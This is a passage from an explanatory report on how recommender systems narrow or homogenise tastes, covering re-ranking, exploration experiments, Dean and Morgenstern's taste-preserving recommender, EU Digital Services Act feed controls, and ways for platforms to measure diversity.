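The smaller penalty reduces predicted clicks by 3.5% and the larger one by 16%. The actual loss is smaller if people tire of a third comedy, because each item's score doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

Re-ranking may also broaden what people choose less than it broadens what they are shown. In the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, plays changed much less than recommendations did. The experiment measured both variety and satisfaction, but it tested two months of improvements together, so it doesn't show how much re-ranking alone lowers satisfaction.

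Re-ranking can reduce narrowing and still make people more alike. Suppose four people each watch a different one of four genres. The service then shows them all the same list, with one title from each genre, and they come to watch all four equally. Each person's entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits, but pooled entropy stays at 2 bits, so a platform that tracked only the pooled figure would see no change. Yet all four people now watch the same mix, whereas before no two shared a genre. A service can limit this convergence by adding different unfamiliar items for different people.

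If people respond by biased assimilation, showing them items they dislike pushes their taste further away from those items. A re-ranker that mixes in opposing political views to reduce polarisation could therefore increase it.

### Exploration on a live platform

Su and colleagues at Google studied item exploration, which means showing new and little-watched videos to find out who likes them. Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. In such tests, exploration often has no effect on engagement or lowers it. Su and colleagues argue that the tests miss a benefit because both groups share one catalogue. If exploration helps a new video find its audience, the system recommends that video to the comparison group too.

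They therefore split the videos as well as the users. One group of users could see only one part of the catalogue, and the comparison group could see only another. For the first group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it had to compete without this help. Over three months, the number of videos that collected at least 10,000 positive reactions was 48% higher with exploration, and the number that reached 10 million was 54% higher.

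Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from having more successful videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the fall in the number of successful videos. The researchers infer that a growing catalogue raises satisfaction, though they expect the gain to level off at some size. This evidence is indirect, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and losing those may affect satisfaction more than adding new videos does.

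A six-week test measured the effects on users directly. For each video, the system estimated a plausible range for the chance that a user would watch to the end, then ranked the video by a random value from that range, so videos with uncertain estimates sometimes ranked high. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, the number of satisfied daily users increased, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. In a separate three-month test, a model trained with exploration data satisfied users better than one trained without it, and its advantage kept growing, even though neither model explored while serving users.

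The rise in topics is evidence of broader choices, but it is small, and people who watch more videos will come across more topics anyway. A count of topics also gives one cooking video as much weight as 80 football videos. In the catalogue experiment, the system chose new videos that resembled what each user had already watched, so a comedy fan might just have got comedies by unknown creators. This kind of exploration spreads attention over more creators, which works against homogenisation, but it may do little to broaden a narrow taste. It could even narrow that taste further if watching a comedy strengthens the taste for comedy in general.

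### A recommender that leaves taste where it was

Dean and Morgenstern try to keep taste constant. They assume biased assimilation, and ⟨u, v⟩ again measures how much a person with taste u likes an item v.

Under this rule, high ratings are almost too easy to get. Suppose the platform's reward is the person's liking, which can be at most 1 per round, and it keeps showing an item that the person likes at a level c_0 above zero. With a constant strength of influence η, the liking c_t after t showings satisfies

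1/c_t² − 1 = (1/c_0² − 1) ÷ (1 + η)^(2t).

For Ana and the political commentator (c_0 = 0.5 and η = 1), the shortfalls from 1 are 0.50, 0.24, 0.08, 0.02 and so on, which add up to about 0.86 however long the service continues. In general, regret never exceeds

(1/c_0² − 1) × (1 + η)² ÷ (η² + 2η),

which is 4 in this case. This is constant regret, far better than the √T of ordinary bandits, and to achieve it the platform has to know only one item that Ana likes at all.

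If the platform doesn't know an item Ana likes, it can take two opposed items, one she likes and one she dislikes, and pick one at random. It shows that item for a number of rounds proportional to log T. If her noisy ratings add up to less than zero, it switches to the other item for good. Expected regret then grows only like log T. Starting with the wrong item does the platform little harm, because disliking that item pushes Ana towards its opposite.

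Low regret here means the platform has changed people's tastes to suit its items. If it shows each person the closest item in the catalogue, tastes converge on those items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If there are fewer items than people, tastes become less varied.

They therefore propose a different reward, ⟨u_t, u_0⟩, which is highest when taste has not moved from its starting direction u_0. Under this reward, repeating the closest item gives linear regret unless the item matches the person's starting taste exactly. If the item is 30° away, taste moves all the way to it, and the reward falls towards cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The platform then loses about 0.13 in every round.

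Their solution is to choose items at random, with probabilities set so that the items' pulls on taste cancel out. Suppose Ana's taste is halfway between comedy and drama, and the service shows two items equally often, one on each side of her taste. If both are 30° from her taste, such as a comedy with some drama in it and a drama with some comedy, then on average each showing multiplies the part of her taste along its original direction by 1 + 0.75η and any sideways part by 1 + 0.25η, where 0.75 is cos² 30° and 0.25 is sin² 30°. After her taste is rescaled to length 1, the sideways part is smaller than before, so chance displacements die out.

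| Angle of each item from her taste | Growth along the original taste | Growth sideways | Result in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.75η | 0.25η | Taste returns to where it started |
| 45° | 0.5η | 0.5η | Taste ends up wherever chance takes it |
| 60° | 0.25η | 0.75η | She likes one item and dislikes the other |

A pure comedy and a pure drama are each 45° from Ana's taste, so even a balanced menu that alternates between them at random does not preserve it. To preserve it, the service needs items close to what she already likes.

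For larger catalogues, the probabilities α_i must make u_0 the dominant eigenvector of the matrix Σ α_i v_i v_iᵀ, meaning the direction that grows fastest under it. Dean and Morgenstern show how to check efficiently whether such probabilities exist, and how to find the ones that maximise the gap between the two fastest growth rates. None exist if the catalogue has too few items around the person's taste.

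They prove that regret then grows only like log T with high probability, provided that η shrinks over time, the user likes every item in the mix and no two of those items are opposed. If η stays constant, each item keeps moving taste away from its target, although taste may stay close to it when η is small. The theorem's constants are very large. In the 30° example, if the proof's main constant is near its stated limit of 175, the bound is uninformative for about the first 60 billion recommendations and covers only users whose taste barely changes with each item.

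The recommender must also know the exact features of every item and the person's initial taste. It can only estimate that taste from ratings, and collecting them changes the taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that if the items cover every feature dimension, noiseless ratings distinguish the initial taste from all nearby ones. They leave noisy ratings to future work. The right mix also depends on how people respond. Under the simple attraction rule, alternating pure comedies and dramas would keep Ana's taste balanced on average.

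In the 30° example, the platform gives up about 13% of its reward, because Ana likes each item at 0.87 but would come to like a repeated item at nearly 1. Ana's loss is harder to measure. Someone who arrives with a narrow taste keeps it, and an earlier feed may have produced it. Dean and Morgenstern note that tastes may also change for internal reasons, without recommendations. A recommender that held Ana to her taste at 16 would hinder the changes that come with growing up. It would guard against homogenisation and polarisation caused by the service, but could leave some people with narrower tastes than they would otherwise have developed.

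### User controls and European law

Users could also decide for themselves how much a feed adapts to them, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives them some control. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. Platforms that offer several versions of a feed must let users switch between them where the feed appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version not based on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the design of their algorithms, but the Act sets no minimum level of variety.

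Platforms differ in what they offer in place of the profiled feed. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. This removes the narrowing caused by personalisation, but it shows people in the same place much the same videos, which could make their tastes more alike. Some other services offer a chronological feed of followed accounts. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, which limited the effect of turning it off.

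The option can also be hard to reach. According to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (EDRi, 2026), filed in Belgium by a network of digital rights groups, YouTube users can get it only by switching off their watch history and losing their past records. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case about Facebook and Instagram, which returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and make the option easy to find. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, and an appeal court upheld the order in March. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

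The Act also requires independent audits, but they can miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors concluded Facebook users could reach the control directly and easily. The Amsterdam court found the opposite for Facebook's home page. YouTube's auditors did a more useful check by comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings.

Ireland's media regulator opened inquiries into Meta's recommender feeds in May 2026. By July, Meta was asking a court to stop them, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

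The European Commission went further on systemic risk on 6 November 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which the Commission considers harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Officials said this was the first time that EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

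The finding concerns what TikTok shows, so the European Commission does not have to prove that anyone's taste has changed. TikTok can still contest it, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The finding was the fifth preliminary one against TikTok, and none had so far led to far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). In February, the Commission had already told TikTok that it needed to adapt its recommender, in a case about addictive design.

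Much less is known about how many people use the alternative feeds. Fabbri writes that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out how often users switch to them. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* reports a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults, most of whom said they wanted profiling off. But people often leave such settings alone. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, cites internal company data showing that often fewer than 2% of minors used optional safety tools such as break reminders and parental controls. If 2% of users switched feeds and the entropy of each one's choices rose by one bit, the average over all users would rise by only 0.02 bits.

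A control that lets users set the variety of recommendations directly would suit someone who wants a broader personalized feed. Fabbri's thesis describes a prototype with sliders for topics and for the diversity of recommendations. Such a slider lets users choose the direction in which their taste develops, although people with the narrowest tastes may be the least likely to move it.

### What a platform should measure

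*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, measures readers' preferences, what the system shows them and what they click on separately. It also cautions that clicks capture attention incompletely, and that a wide range of categories or publishers does not amount to a wide range of political views. A platform needs all three kinds of measurement, along with a comparison suited to the remedy:

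| Remedy | Comparison | Sign that it works | Side effect to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | Same recommender without the penalty | Each person chooses more widely over a month | People's choices become more alike |
| Exploration | Separate users and separate catalogues | More creators find an audience, and users stay satisfied | Each person gets new items of the same old kind |
| Keeping taste stationary | Ordinary and random recommendations | Choices from a test menu change little | People who would have broadened their taste do not |
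| Feed option or slider | Random invitations to try it | Invited users choose more widely | Everyone who switches sees the same hits |

Random invitations are useful because people who look for a control on their own probably differ from those who don't. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited avoids that problem, even if only some of those invited accept.

To detect changes in taste, the platform could give a random sample of each group the same balanced menus for a week every few months, as Hohnhold and colleagues did with ads.

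Measured entropy tends to rise as people watch more, even if their tastes stay the same. Someone equally likely to choose any of four genres has an average entropy of 0.75 bits after two choices and close to 2 bits after many. A remedy that only gets people to watch more will therefore seem to broaden their choices, so the platform should compare equal numbers of choices per person.

An evaluation of how varied users' choices are should also count the people who leave. Suppose the choices of half of a service's users have an entropy of 1 bit and those of the other half have 2 bits, for an average of 1.5. If half of the narrower group quits because of a new feed, the average among the remaining users rises to 1.67 bits, although nobody's choices have become more varied.
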